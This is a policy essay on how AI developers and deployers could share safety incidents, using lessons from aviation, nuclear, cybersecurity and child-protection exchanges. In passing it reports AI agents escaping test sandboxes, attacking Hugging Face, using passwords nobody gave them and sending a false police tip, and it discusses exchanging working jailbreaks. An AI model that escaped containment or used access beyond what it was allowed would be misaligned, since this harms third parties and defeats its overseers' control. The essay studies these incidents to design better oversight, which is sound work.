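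This arrangement keeps airlines willing to contribute by giving them a say over what a public investigator may publish. The NTSB can accept that because it has the legal power to obtain an aircraft's flight recorders. An AI exchange could reasonably copy the rule only where investigators have a similar power to obtain the original logs. Without that power, members could use the exchange to keep the best evidence of a disaster out of an official report.

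*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, an audit that Congress ordered, found that the regulator's own inspectors still had limited access to ASIAS. They may therefore not see industry-wide patterns that would help them check an airline.

### When only six companies could be the source

ASIAS and NASA's system both rely on removing names. Suppose one of 30,000 pilots files a report, and the published version includes a detail that fits only a third of them, such as the type of aircraft, so 10,000 pilots could still have written it. If every detail fit a third of the pilots and the details were unrelated, a reader would need nine or ten to identify the pilot.

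With six AI developers, the same proportion leaves two possible sources. A detail that narrows the field this far, perhaps that the agent had access to a certain kind of tool, raises a well-informed reader's chance of naming the source from one in six to one in two. A second such detail would usually identify the developer.

People who work for one of the six companies have the most to gain from identifying the developer behind a report, and they are also the best placed to do it. They can rule out their own employer, so their chance of guessing correctly starts at one in five. If their employer is one of the two companies that fit the detail, they know the report came from the other.

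An agent's transcript may also reveal its source even if it names no one. Models differ in the phrases they use most and in how they lay out plans and format tool calls, and engineers who test rivals' models learn to recognise these patterns. An editor could paraphrase the transcript to hide these patterns, but might remove the wording that explains why the agent misunderstood its instructions.

An exchange can make it harder to guess which company a case came from by waiting several months and then publishing similar cases together. This may work for general guidance, but it's too slow for an urgent warning. Including reports from deployers helps more, because if 500 companies use a model, readers can't easily tell which one had the failure, though it may still be obvious whose model failed.

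For urgent reports among leading developers, it would often be more honest to drop anonymity. Members could identify themselves to one another, restrict the reports to a few readers, and strictly limit how they are used. A contributor that expects anonymity and doesn't get it is likely to disclose less in its next report.

### Counting an attack without revealing who saw it

Developers can use cryptography to answer some questions without anyone seeing the underlying data. For example, six developers could learn how many of them have seen the same attack without any of them having to admit that it was a target.

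Developers first have to agree on what counts as the same attack. Searching for identical text would miss an attacker who had changed a word, so the exchange could send each developer a small program that recognises the technique. Each developer runs the program on its own logs and gets 1 if it finds the technique or 0 if it doesn't. This is called federated analysis, because each developer analyses its own data and the logs stay where they are.

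Secure computation then adds up the answers without revealing them. Each developer picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to server A. The developer subtracts that number from its answer, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the result to server B, which a different organisation runs.

| Developer | Answer (kept private) | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
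| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| 4 | 1 | 61 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 48 | 52 |
| 6 | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Total | | 323 | 281 |

The two totals add up to 604. The hundreds come only from the added 100s, so dropping them leaves 4, the number of developers that saw the attack. Each server received numbers that look random, and it can learn nothing about any developer from them. If the operators of the two servers compared their lists, they could recover every answer. The developers therefore still have to trust the operators not to do this, but neither operator can recover the answers alone.

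Such a count would be useful because an attack seen by one developer may be a local problem, while an attack seen by four suggests a campaign that calls for a common defence. A deployers' exchange could similarly ask how many members' agents had tried a password that nobody gave them.

The method keeps each member's answer private during the calculation, but the resulting count can still reveal it. If the count is six, everyone knows that all six members were attacked. If it is two, each of the two targets knows that one of its five rivals was also attacked. Someone could also run the query with five members, repeat it with all six, and subtract to get the sixth member's answer. The exchange could refuse to release counts below three and limit repeated queries, but it would then withhold some of the results that members most want.

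Statisticians often use differential privacy, which hides individuals by adding a small random error to a total. An average error of one doesn't matter in a count of 4,000 pilots out of 6,000, but it could change a count of four developers out of six to three, which is only half, or to five, which is nearly all.

The calculation also cannot verify that a developer's answer is true. A developer could enter 0 to avoid embarrassment, and the count would be wrong without anyone knowing. An auditor could run the same program on a sample of each company's logs, but this would require some of the access that the method was meant to avoid.

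Federated analysis is harder to apply to narrative reports. It can count a pattern that someone has already described, but an investigator reading a report often does not yet know what the pattern is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they had a mistaken idea of how the scoring program worked. Nobody would have thought to write a query for that in advance, so investigators had to read what the agents wrote. An investigator working from an outside report would also want to ask the contributor questions.

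Software can help sort narratives. By 2013, ASIAS was using text analysis to track seven kinds of event in airlines' safety reports, with five or six more in development. But people had chosen those categories. Rosenkrans reported that analysts used the results to follow trends, not to calculate rates. An AI model running inside each company could write an anonymous summary of an incident, but the company would control the model and therefore what the summary left out.

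### Whether anyone can enforce a use restriction

If members exchange detailed reports, a restriction on use has to provide much of the protection that anonymity cannot. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses is one such restriction.

Suppose a developer shares 5,000 jailbreaks along with its model's responses. A rival trains a filter on them to block similar attacks, as the developer intended. The rival's engineers also find that the examples help their model tell a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework, so it refuses fewer harmless requests and customers like it better. Making the product safer has also made it more appealing, and no clear line separates the permitted benefit from the commercial one.

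Other uses would be plain breaches. The rival might train its general model on the responses to copy skills that have nothing to do with safety, or give its sales staff a list of the contributor's failures. Contributors have some ways to catch this:

- They can send each recipient a slightly different version of a dataset, so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it.
- They can plant a few invented facts and later test whether a rival's model knows them.
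- The contract can require recipients to record who opened the data and which training runs used it, and let an auditor inspect the records.
- Recipients can keep the data with a safety team that has no part in product decisions.

A careful cheat could avoid most of these measures. Rewording a dataset removes the planted facts, and a model that doesn't repeat them may still have trained on the rest of the data. An engineer who reads a report and thinks of a better way to train a model leaves no evidence of having used it. Separating safety staff from product staff also slows the application of legitimate lessons to products, where most safety improvements have to end up.

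Penalties deter misuse less when it is hard to detect. If misuse is worth $2 million to a company and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make misuse unprofitable on average. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach far beyond the harm it caused, so members could not simply write a fine of that size into their agreement. Expulsion may be a stronger threat, especially if the company still needs what the other members share.

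An exchange can reduce the problem by handing over less data. It might run the 5,000 jailbreaks against each member's model and report which kinds succeeded. The member would then receive half of the prompts of each successful kind, which is enough to fix the weakness. The exchange would keep the other half to test whether the fix works on prompts that the engineers haven't seen. But the member would have to trust the exchange with a list of attacks that work on its model.

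The carmakers' record is little evidence of whether use restrictions work for detailed reports. MITRE's *Merging Auto Technologies with Crash Data Saves Lives on U.S. Roads* (2025) says that members share data knowing it is "never used for competitive advantage", but this is the operator's own assurance. That promise is also easier to keep with averages, which contain little for a rival to steal. Even the intended use can bring a competitive advantage, since a carmaker that learns its brakes are below average is supposed to improve them and may well sell more cars as a result.

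### What a trusted intermediary can do, and how it can fail

A trusted intermediary can do much of what the other methods cannot. It can read whole narratives, ask a contributor what happened, and compare a deployer's log with the developer's record of the same session, while rivals need to see only the lessons drawn from this material. It can also do the tedious work of making records comparable. MITRE, for example, had to translate each carmaker's feature names into common terms and reconcile police records that differed from state to state.

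Cars and aviation are encouraging examples, but they are not independent, because the same organisation runs both programmes and the founders of the car partnership, PARTS, set out to copy the aviation one. Each programme also has the support of a government agency, and PARTS gets all its money from its agency. Six AI developers could easily fund an intermediary themselves, but it would then depend on the companies whose failures it examines. It would depend on them less if they paid several years in advance into a fund that no single member could cut off.

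Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for cars. The crash records in the January 2025 study ended in September 2023, and the August 2026 study used records from the same period. People keep cars for many years, so the results still apply to millions of vehicles on the road. A three-year-old finding about AI agents would mostly concern models that nobody uses any more. ASIAS is faster, but one airline, PSA, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in the programme's dashboards.

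On 29 January 2025 an airliner operated by the same airline, PSA, collided with an army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's report shows that ASIAS had found some risk of collisions between aeroplanes and helicopters near two bridges in the area. ASIAS could not detect the same risk closer to the airport, because the cockpit system that instructs pilots how to avoid another aircraft doesn't give those instructions at low altitude. The system does give milder warnings there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for their airlines' safety programmes.

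Investigators also had trouble counting the earlier close calls. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that later estimates conflicted with the first ones, which came from ASIAS. According to FedScoop, the NTSB concluded that limited access to and use of such data had made it harder for industry and government to identify hazards. The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway approach and failed to act on warnings. The collision therefore does not show that pooling data is useless, but even a trustworthy, competent intermediary can miss a danger that its members' equipment does not record. An AI exchange whose members delete logs after 30 days would have the same problem.

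An intermediary would hold working jailbreaks and unpatched flaws from every leading developer, which would make it a better target for spies than any one of them. It could keep the most dangerous material on machines with no internet connection, or leave it with the contributors and visit them to read it, but either option would slow its work.

Under the carmakers' rule, any one member can block a study. This reassures prospective members, but it also lets the company with the worst record on a subject quietly stop the group from studying it. An AI exchange could require a unanimous vote to change the rules on who sees the data, but let a majority that includes some deployers and independent members approve a study. A member that disliked the study could refuse to supply new data, but the exchange should then publish how many members refused.

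Finally, the charter has to specify what happens to the raw data if the intermediary closes, is sold or receives a subpoena. It could set a date for deleting each file and require the intermediary to tell contributors about any legal demand where the law allows. Because investigators need old logs, the intermediary would have to keep a file past its deletion date once an investigation had begun. The members should settle these terms before the first report arrives, because afterwards each will know whose secrets are in the files.

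## How wide membership can grow before trust fails

A charter that works for six companies may not work for a hundred. Each new member of an exchange may have seen a failure that the others missed, but it could also leak reports, read them without contributing its own, or use them to improve its products.

To illustrate how these effects grow, suppose each member has a 5% chance of seeing a particular rare failure in a year and a 1% chance of leaking what the exchange sends it, and that these chances are independent. These percentages are invented, but the table uses the real sizes of the Frontier Model Forum, the child-protection exchange Lantern, and the alliance behind SAFE.

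| Members | Chance that at least one sees the failure | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 6% |
| 31 | 80% | 27% |
| 120 | Almost 100% | 70% |

An exchange gains a lot of evidence by growing from 6 members to 31, but much less by growing from 31 to 120, which also more than doubles the chance of a leak. Real members aren't interchangeable, though, and the first hospital may add more than a seventh developer. The right size also depends on what members share, since leaking a page of general advice hardly matters but leaking a working jailbreak might.

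### How ISACs keep their members' trust

American banks founded FS-ISAC, one of the first ISACs, in 1999. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's ISAC, said on a conference panel that the banks were at first reluctant to attach their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). FS-ISAC made sharing easier, and once members saw who was contributing, they contributed more. Many proposals for sharing AI safety data depend on hiding the contributor's name, but Anderson's account suggests that naming contributors can help when members know one another. It probably helps less in a group of several hundred.

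Members that contribute little can still gain a lot. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers attacking large American banks knocked out a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with one of their targets. According to Anderson, FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart.

ISACs rarely publish how many members contribute and how many only receive. In 2024, one company supplied most of the material open to all participants in the US government's automated channel, so a group with many members can have very few contributors.

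ISACs commonly manage their size by limiting how widely members may share each message. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of security response teams maintains, the sender sets this limit by giving each message one of five labels.

| Label | Who may see the message | What might carry it in an AI exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it | A working method of escaping a sandbox |
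| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Jailbreaks for engineers to test |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to protect themselves | A flaw in a tool that customers use |
| Green | The wider community, but not through public channels | A rule for detecting agents that use stolen passwords |
| Clear | Anyone | General advice on agents' permissions |

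The protocol has no penalty for ignoring a label, so an exchange has to enforce the labels through its membership contract. Contributors may also label too cautiously. If a company's lawyers mark every report red, the engineers who could fix a problem may never hear of it. An exchange could require contributors to follow each red report with a green summary within a few days.

AI could make this harder. The ISAC leaders on the 2026 panel hoped AI would help them analyse and distribute warnings faster, but worried that it would lower their quality. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre said members would lose trust if automated sharing produced noise. Lindemoen also feared that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who handled it. For example, a tool that summarised red and green reports together could put restricted details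 into a message that anyone in the community may forward. Health-ISAC is exploring more modest uses, such as sending alerts faster and collating public information for its daily reports.

### Lantern's 31 companies

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, has 60 member companies, according to its *2025 Transparency report*. Only 31 had enrolled in Lantern, its exchange, by the end of 2025. A company that finds abuse on its service can send other participants a "signal", such as a web address, a username or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file), so they can look for related activity on theirs.

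The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* shows why a different kind of member can be valuable. Meta was investigating a man who had shared abuse material and was coordinating exploitation that appeared to involve payments. Meta's signals led Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to a network of 18 accounts, and Block closed and reported them. Meta could not see the payments, and Block would have had difficulty recognising what they were for on its own. Three financial institutions have now joined the 28 technology companies.

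Fifteen of Lantern's 31 members shared signals in 2025. Eight others met its standard for engagement by giving feedback on signals or reporting their outcomes. The remaining eight, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives comparable figures for the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies meeting the engagement standard | 12 | 23 |
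| Companies sharing signals | 8 | 15 |
| Accounts that members acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses that members acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that members acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Participation almost doubled while action against accounts fell by 69%. This doesn't prove that growth made Lantern less useful, because members report results voluntarily and the Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how members track those results. But the Tech Coalition also says that information about accounts has declined and that some signals concern activity other companies have already dealt with. Only 6,941 of the 983,602 signals in 2025 contained account information. Most of the rest were web addresses and hashes, which are easier to send in bulk.

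Applicants must show that they have staff who can investigate signals by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their information. They then sign a legal agreement and complete training and a review every year. Members must check a signal before uploading it, and recipients must investigate for themselves before acting. For especially sensitive cases, in which the main suspect is a child, the sender works with the Tech Coalition to limit the signal to the company directly concerned.

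These rules respond partly to a human rights assessment that the Tech Coalition commissioned from BSR, a consultancy, before the launch. BSR warned that laws might pressure members to act on every signal, which could lead some to act automatically and deter others from taking part. If members acted automatically, an innocent person could lose accounts on several services because of one company's mistake.

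BSR also recommended exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers once Lantern matured. The 2025 report mentions neither, and it gives no error rate. Members removed 44,210 of their own signals that year, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the type and removal date of each, so nobody can work out later how many were mistakes. BSR acknowledged that openness may help offenders evade the system or expose members to legal scrutiny, and suggested giving some information only to selected outsiders.

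### The counter-terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of hashes. When one member finds a terrorist propaganda video, it can add the video's hash, and the others can look for copies without receiving the video. The database held hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*.

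A leak of the hashes would do far less harm than a leak of the videos themselves, which makes it easier for GIFCT to grow. Seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT has also begun helping applicants meet its membership criteria, which a partner used to do, and it offers companies human rights training. It activated its procedure for sharing information during attacks 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024.

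A hash identifies a file but not the reason someone posted it. A supporter may post an execution video as propaganda, and a human rights investigator may post the same video as evidence. If members removed every match, they would remove both, and people outside GIFCT can't inspect the database to find such errors. A GIFCT working group concluded that additional sharing needed guardrails and consultation with human rights experts (*Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*). GIFCT's summary of 2025 doesn't include the number of posts members removed because of the database or the number of wrong removals.

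AI companies can't copy this method directly, because rewording a jailbreak changes its hash. They could share the kind of recognition program that federated analysis uses, or a test that shows whether a model is vulnerable to the technique. They could share either tool with many more companies than the original jailbreak, although a skilled attacker might learn something from the tool.

### What different AI participants need

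A small developer may have two people working on safety and nothing to report for months. An exchange that expelled members for sending no reports would lose some of the companies that most need its warnings. Lantern avoids this by counting feedback as a contribution. A small AI developer could give feedback by running a shared test on its own model and reporting the result, which would help larger members learn how widespread a weakness is.

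Developers of open-weight models can't monitor downloaded copies, so they depend on hosting companies and deployers to report problems. They also can't force anyone to install a repaired version, so a confidential warning to the developer achieves less than it would for a closed model. If a jailbreak works on copies already running in hospitals, someone has to tell the hospitals, which makes the jailbreak harder to keep secret.

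Deployers mostly need instructions, such as which tool to update or which permission to remove, and they can usually follow them without seeing the attack. SAFE could send such instructions to hundreds of companies while a few engineers worked on the dangerous details.

Civil society groups may hear from people who have been harmed by an AI system but are not customers of any member. They can also ask whether an exchange serves the public or only its members. An advisory board, which BSR recommended for Lantern, would give them a role without access to live exploits. But a board that sees only what members choose to show it can't judge much, so a few vetted researchers should be able to examine a sample of the original reports.

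### Sharing between the United States and China

Chinese developers make some of the world's leading models, and an exchange that leaves them out will miss failures that occur only in those models. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, suggests that the two governments notify each other of serious incidents through existing secure contacts. An incident would qualify if it did any of the following:

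- killed or seriously harmed more than one person
- caused losses above $200,000
- seriously breached critical infrastructure, or disrupted it for more than an hour

The reporting government would send a short summary within 48 hours, describing the model, the failure, the damage and whether the incident was under control. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports. According to the memo, the system would work best if it were voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

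The financial threshold is $200,000, compared with $1 billion in California's law, so it could include many ordinary business losses, while an escape that did no damage would not count. The 48 hours also start when the incident happens, but in 2026 companies sometimes took weeks to notice what their agents had done.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. American developers accuse Chinese labs of copying their models, and the antitrust bill of July 2026 treats China as a threat that American companies should cooperate against. A joint review group would show each country's engineers where the other's systems were weak. Neither government could easily check whether the other was withholding its worst incidents.

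The memo's best argument is that one country could mistake an accident for an attack. If the victim of the July intrusion had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have suspected the American government before anyone traced the agents to OpenAI. A message that the agents had escaped from a company's test, with the addresses to block, could have reduced that risk without revealing much about the model. The two governments could start with such messages and leave joint analysis for later, though the company would first have to recognise the agents as its own.

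### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Some findings may be too dangerous to share even in a carefully vetted exchange. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

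*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. A developer that hears about a jailbreak can repair its own model, but a weakness in the encryption that protects banks and websites requires every organisation using the affected encryption methods to replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own replacement by several years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, anyone who obtained the companies' techniques could try to develop them into a working attack.

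Anthropic had published an earlier set of discoveries openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so cryptographers could study the results without putting anyone at risk.

The companies shared the later findings in more detail with some groups than with others. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, and the testing centre CAISI. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, received a briefing, but its chief executive said it could not yet share all the details, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Everyone else received advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods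 designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say these methods don't share the weaknesses. Organisations can follow this advice without knowing what the weaknesses are, which is a good reason to withhold the details.

Secrecy still caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail led to speculation that common forms of encryption had already failed. Organisations also didn't know which of their systems to replace first. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, others may find them too, so secrecy may not give organisations much extra time.

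The NSA is considering stricter controls on AI-powered cryptography research, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). AI researchers might need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might get the first look at significant findings. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to decide who sees this work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the controls to fail because foreign companies will continue the research, and said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

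The NSA has the expertise to judge these findings, but it isn't a trusted intermediary in the sense used here, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about. Its public call to replace the older methods is evidence against the worst suspicion, that it would keep the weaknesses to itself. An exchange that regularly handled such findings would still need someone outside the agency to review how long they stayed secret.

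### One large exchange or several linked ones

INHOPE, an example of smaller bodies working together, links 57 child-protection hotlines in 52 countries. The hotlines identified and exchanged more than 4.7 million records of suspected abuse material in 2025, according to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*. Linked bodies can therefore handle a large volume, at least when they all exchange the same kind of record, but accounts of AI incidents vary much more.

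Linked exchanges can also miss patterns. Suppose three deployers report the same flaw, and each is equally likely to belong to any of three exchanges. All three reports reach the same exchange only one time in nine. Two times in nine, each exchange receives a single report, so none sees a pattern. One large exchange would always receive all three. A common index of short summaries could reveal the pattern, unless the summaries omitted the detail that connects the cases.

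For now, it seems safer to start with a few small groups that handle working attacks and pass lessons to a much larger one. A small group can admit more members later, but it can't take back what it has already shared. This would be the wrong choice if most of the important patterns spanned several groups, or if warnings took weeks to pass between them.

Both conditions can be tested. Researchers could pool old reports from several exchanges and count the patterns that no single exchange had found. The exchanges could also run drills, in which one issues a harmless test warning and the others record when their members act on it. If members act within hours, little is lost by keeping the exchanges separate, but if they take weeks, the case for a single exchange is stronger.

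The case for staying small depends on whether existing members become less candid when newcomers arrive. Lantern's figures don't show whether the eight companies that shared signals in 2024 sent more or fewer after others joined. The Frontier Model Forum could test this during its planned pilot with non-members by recording how many working examples each of its six members shares before and after the newcomers join. If the six began sending summaries instead, the exchange would have grown too wide for sharing working examples, even if the total number of reports had risen.

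## Whether shared reports change what companies do

An exchange prevents harm only if a report leads someone to do something differently and the change works. An exchange could have the right members, sound legal protection and sensible rules on data, and still prevent no harm.

### Five steps from a report to a working fix

In 2017 the crew of an American airliner mistakenly landed on a taxiway at an airport with no control tower. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the crew reported the error voluntarily and told investigators that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Once investigators knew this, they could deal with the hazard quickly.

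A full feedback loop has five steps. Someone reports an event, analysts work out why it happened, they recommend a change, organisations adopt it, and someone checks that it worked. Every step is harder with AI than with runway lights, which anyone can check by looking to see whether they are on.

| Step | How it fails | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Nobody notices the event, or nobody tells the people who could act | Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police |
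| Analysis | Staff settle for too narrow an explanation | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious scanning to a security test and advised that the test could continue |
| Recommendation | The advice doesn't tell people what to do first | After the cryptographic findings of December 2026, organisations heard that they should upgrade, but not which systems were most exposed |
| Adoption | Companies accept the advice and put it off | FAR.AI finds that developers set their own timetables for repairing jailbreaks |
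| Check | A test confirms the repair of one weakness and misses the next | OpenAI resumed testing a day after reporting the Artifactory flaw, and agents found another way out within two days |

Losses compound across the steps. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, about 33% of events end in a confirmed fix. If adoption succeeds only 20% of the time and the other steps stay at 80%, the figure falls to 8%. Perfect reporting would then raise it only to 10%, so an exchange in that position would gain little by asking for more reports.

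### How American airlines chose what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Government and industry responded in 1997 by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members included airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA. The goal was to cut fatal accidents per million flight hours by 80% by 2007, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

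Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team started with the three kinds of accident that killed the most people, including controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

1. Analysts took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries, set out the sequence of events in each, and listed what people had done wrong or failed to do.
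2. They proposed 106 possible measures and scored each for its likely effect on such accidents.
3. A separate group asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable in time, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public.
4. The best measures became eight projects, with plans that named who would do what, by when and at what cost.
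5. A permanent group ranked projects from all the studies, tracked their progress and estimated how much risk each had removed.

Most of this is ordinary project management, but few safety data exchanges do it. Members also sent senior officials who could commit their organisations to specific actions. The team was voluntary, but it expected every member to support a decision once they had agreed on it. Airlines have a further reason to act because FAA inspectors ask whether they have considered the risks the team identified, and may watch them more closely if they have not.

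In one case, pilots reported that the system warning them of nearby terrain sometimes sounded when they were in no danger, and they were starting to discount it. Analysts at ASIAS, the airlines' data-sharing programme, worked out which conditions set off the needless warnings. The team then developed two measures to reduce them, and the FAA says that reports of such warnings fell. A fall in reports is weak evidence by itself, because pilots might have tired of complaining. But aircraft also record data automatically, so analysts can check the pilots' accounts against that data. An AI exchange could similarly check reports against agents' logs.

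### What lies behind the 83% fall

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The FAA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". But *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a web page about the team's measures, attributes the whole fall to those measures.

Flying was already getting safer worldwide. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) reports one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) notes that the risk has halved roughly every ten years for five decades. If American risk had only followed that trend, it would have fallen from 100 to 50 over the decade. It fell to 17, so the trend could account for 50 of the 83 points. This split is rough because the team's work also contributed to the trend. China,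 for example, committed to 27 of the team's measures.

The starting point may also have made the result look better. The team formed after an unusual run of crashes, and runs of bad luck tend to end whether or not anyone responds well. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one crash can change the figures noticeably. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, totaling 13.9 "full planeload equivalents". On this measure, an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. One more crash with no survivors would have raised the 23-year total by 7%.

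In 2007 the team estimated its own contribution at 73%. Analysts reached that figure by estimating how much of the risk in past accidents each project would have removed, so the figure depends on expert scores rather than on what happened afterwards. They also estimated that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Even if the scores were several times too high, the plan would have saved more than it cost.

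The most important qualification for AI is that the team's early studies relied mainly on reports from official accident investigations. ASIAS began only in 2007, when the decade was nearly over. The 83% fall is therefore much better evidence for joint analysis and firm commitments than for pooling confidential data. Confidential data became more important later, and by 2018 the team's latest 22 measures had all drawn on ASIAS. By then there were too few fatal crashes to show how much those measures helped.

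An AI exchange could start the same way, by applying the team's method to the public investigations of 2026, without waiting for competitors to trust one another with confidential information.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. They did so because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all of them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants. Joseph Rees's history of the institute takes its title, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this shared exposure.

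The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on preparation and review. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. The loaned inspectors took ideas back to their own companies. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. Each plant had to document what it would do about its own problems.

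INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president showed all the grades to the 26 utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. About 40% of sites received a 1 and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it there. One chief executive told Rees that this was "management by embarrassment". After seeing the grades, better-run utilities also offered to lend staff to those in trouble.

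Utilities had a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged less to insure the best-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had found equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO's power also depended on the regulator. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job, but letters and meetings achieved too little. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The company couldn't easily dismiss criticism from its peers while the NRC was keeping the plant closed.

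Rees also found that wide circulation made INPO's reports less candid. At first every utility received them, and INPO's staff softened the wording because chief executives worried about the risks. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. An AI exchange could similarly give each developer a blunt private assessment and show its rivals' chief executives only the grade.

### How much credit INPO deserves

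*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that the process used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites MIT modelling from 1998, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

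Other changes also made plants safer. After some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety before and after the sales with changes at other reactors over the same period, and found that it improved after ownership changed and price regulation ended. INPO can't explain that difference, because it inspected both groups. Its inspections may still have raised standards at every plant, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate because there were no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

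The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how a mature system can fail. In 2002 workers discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not adequately reviewed relevant operating experience. The system failed at the analysis stage, even though INPO, the industry organisation responsible for spreading such lessons, was more than 20 years old. The NRC had recently put Davis-Besse in its top category for performance. The task force made 51 recommendations for the NRC, whose senior managers endorsed all but two.

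The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended publicly naming the best plants and those that needed special attention, but the utilities rejected the proposal. Publication might have helped the public judge INPO's work, but it might also have led inspectors to soften their findings again.

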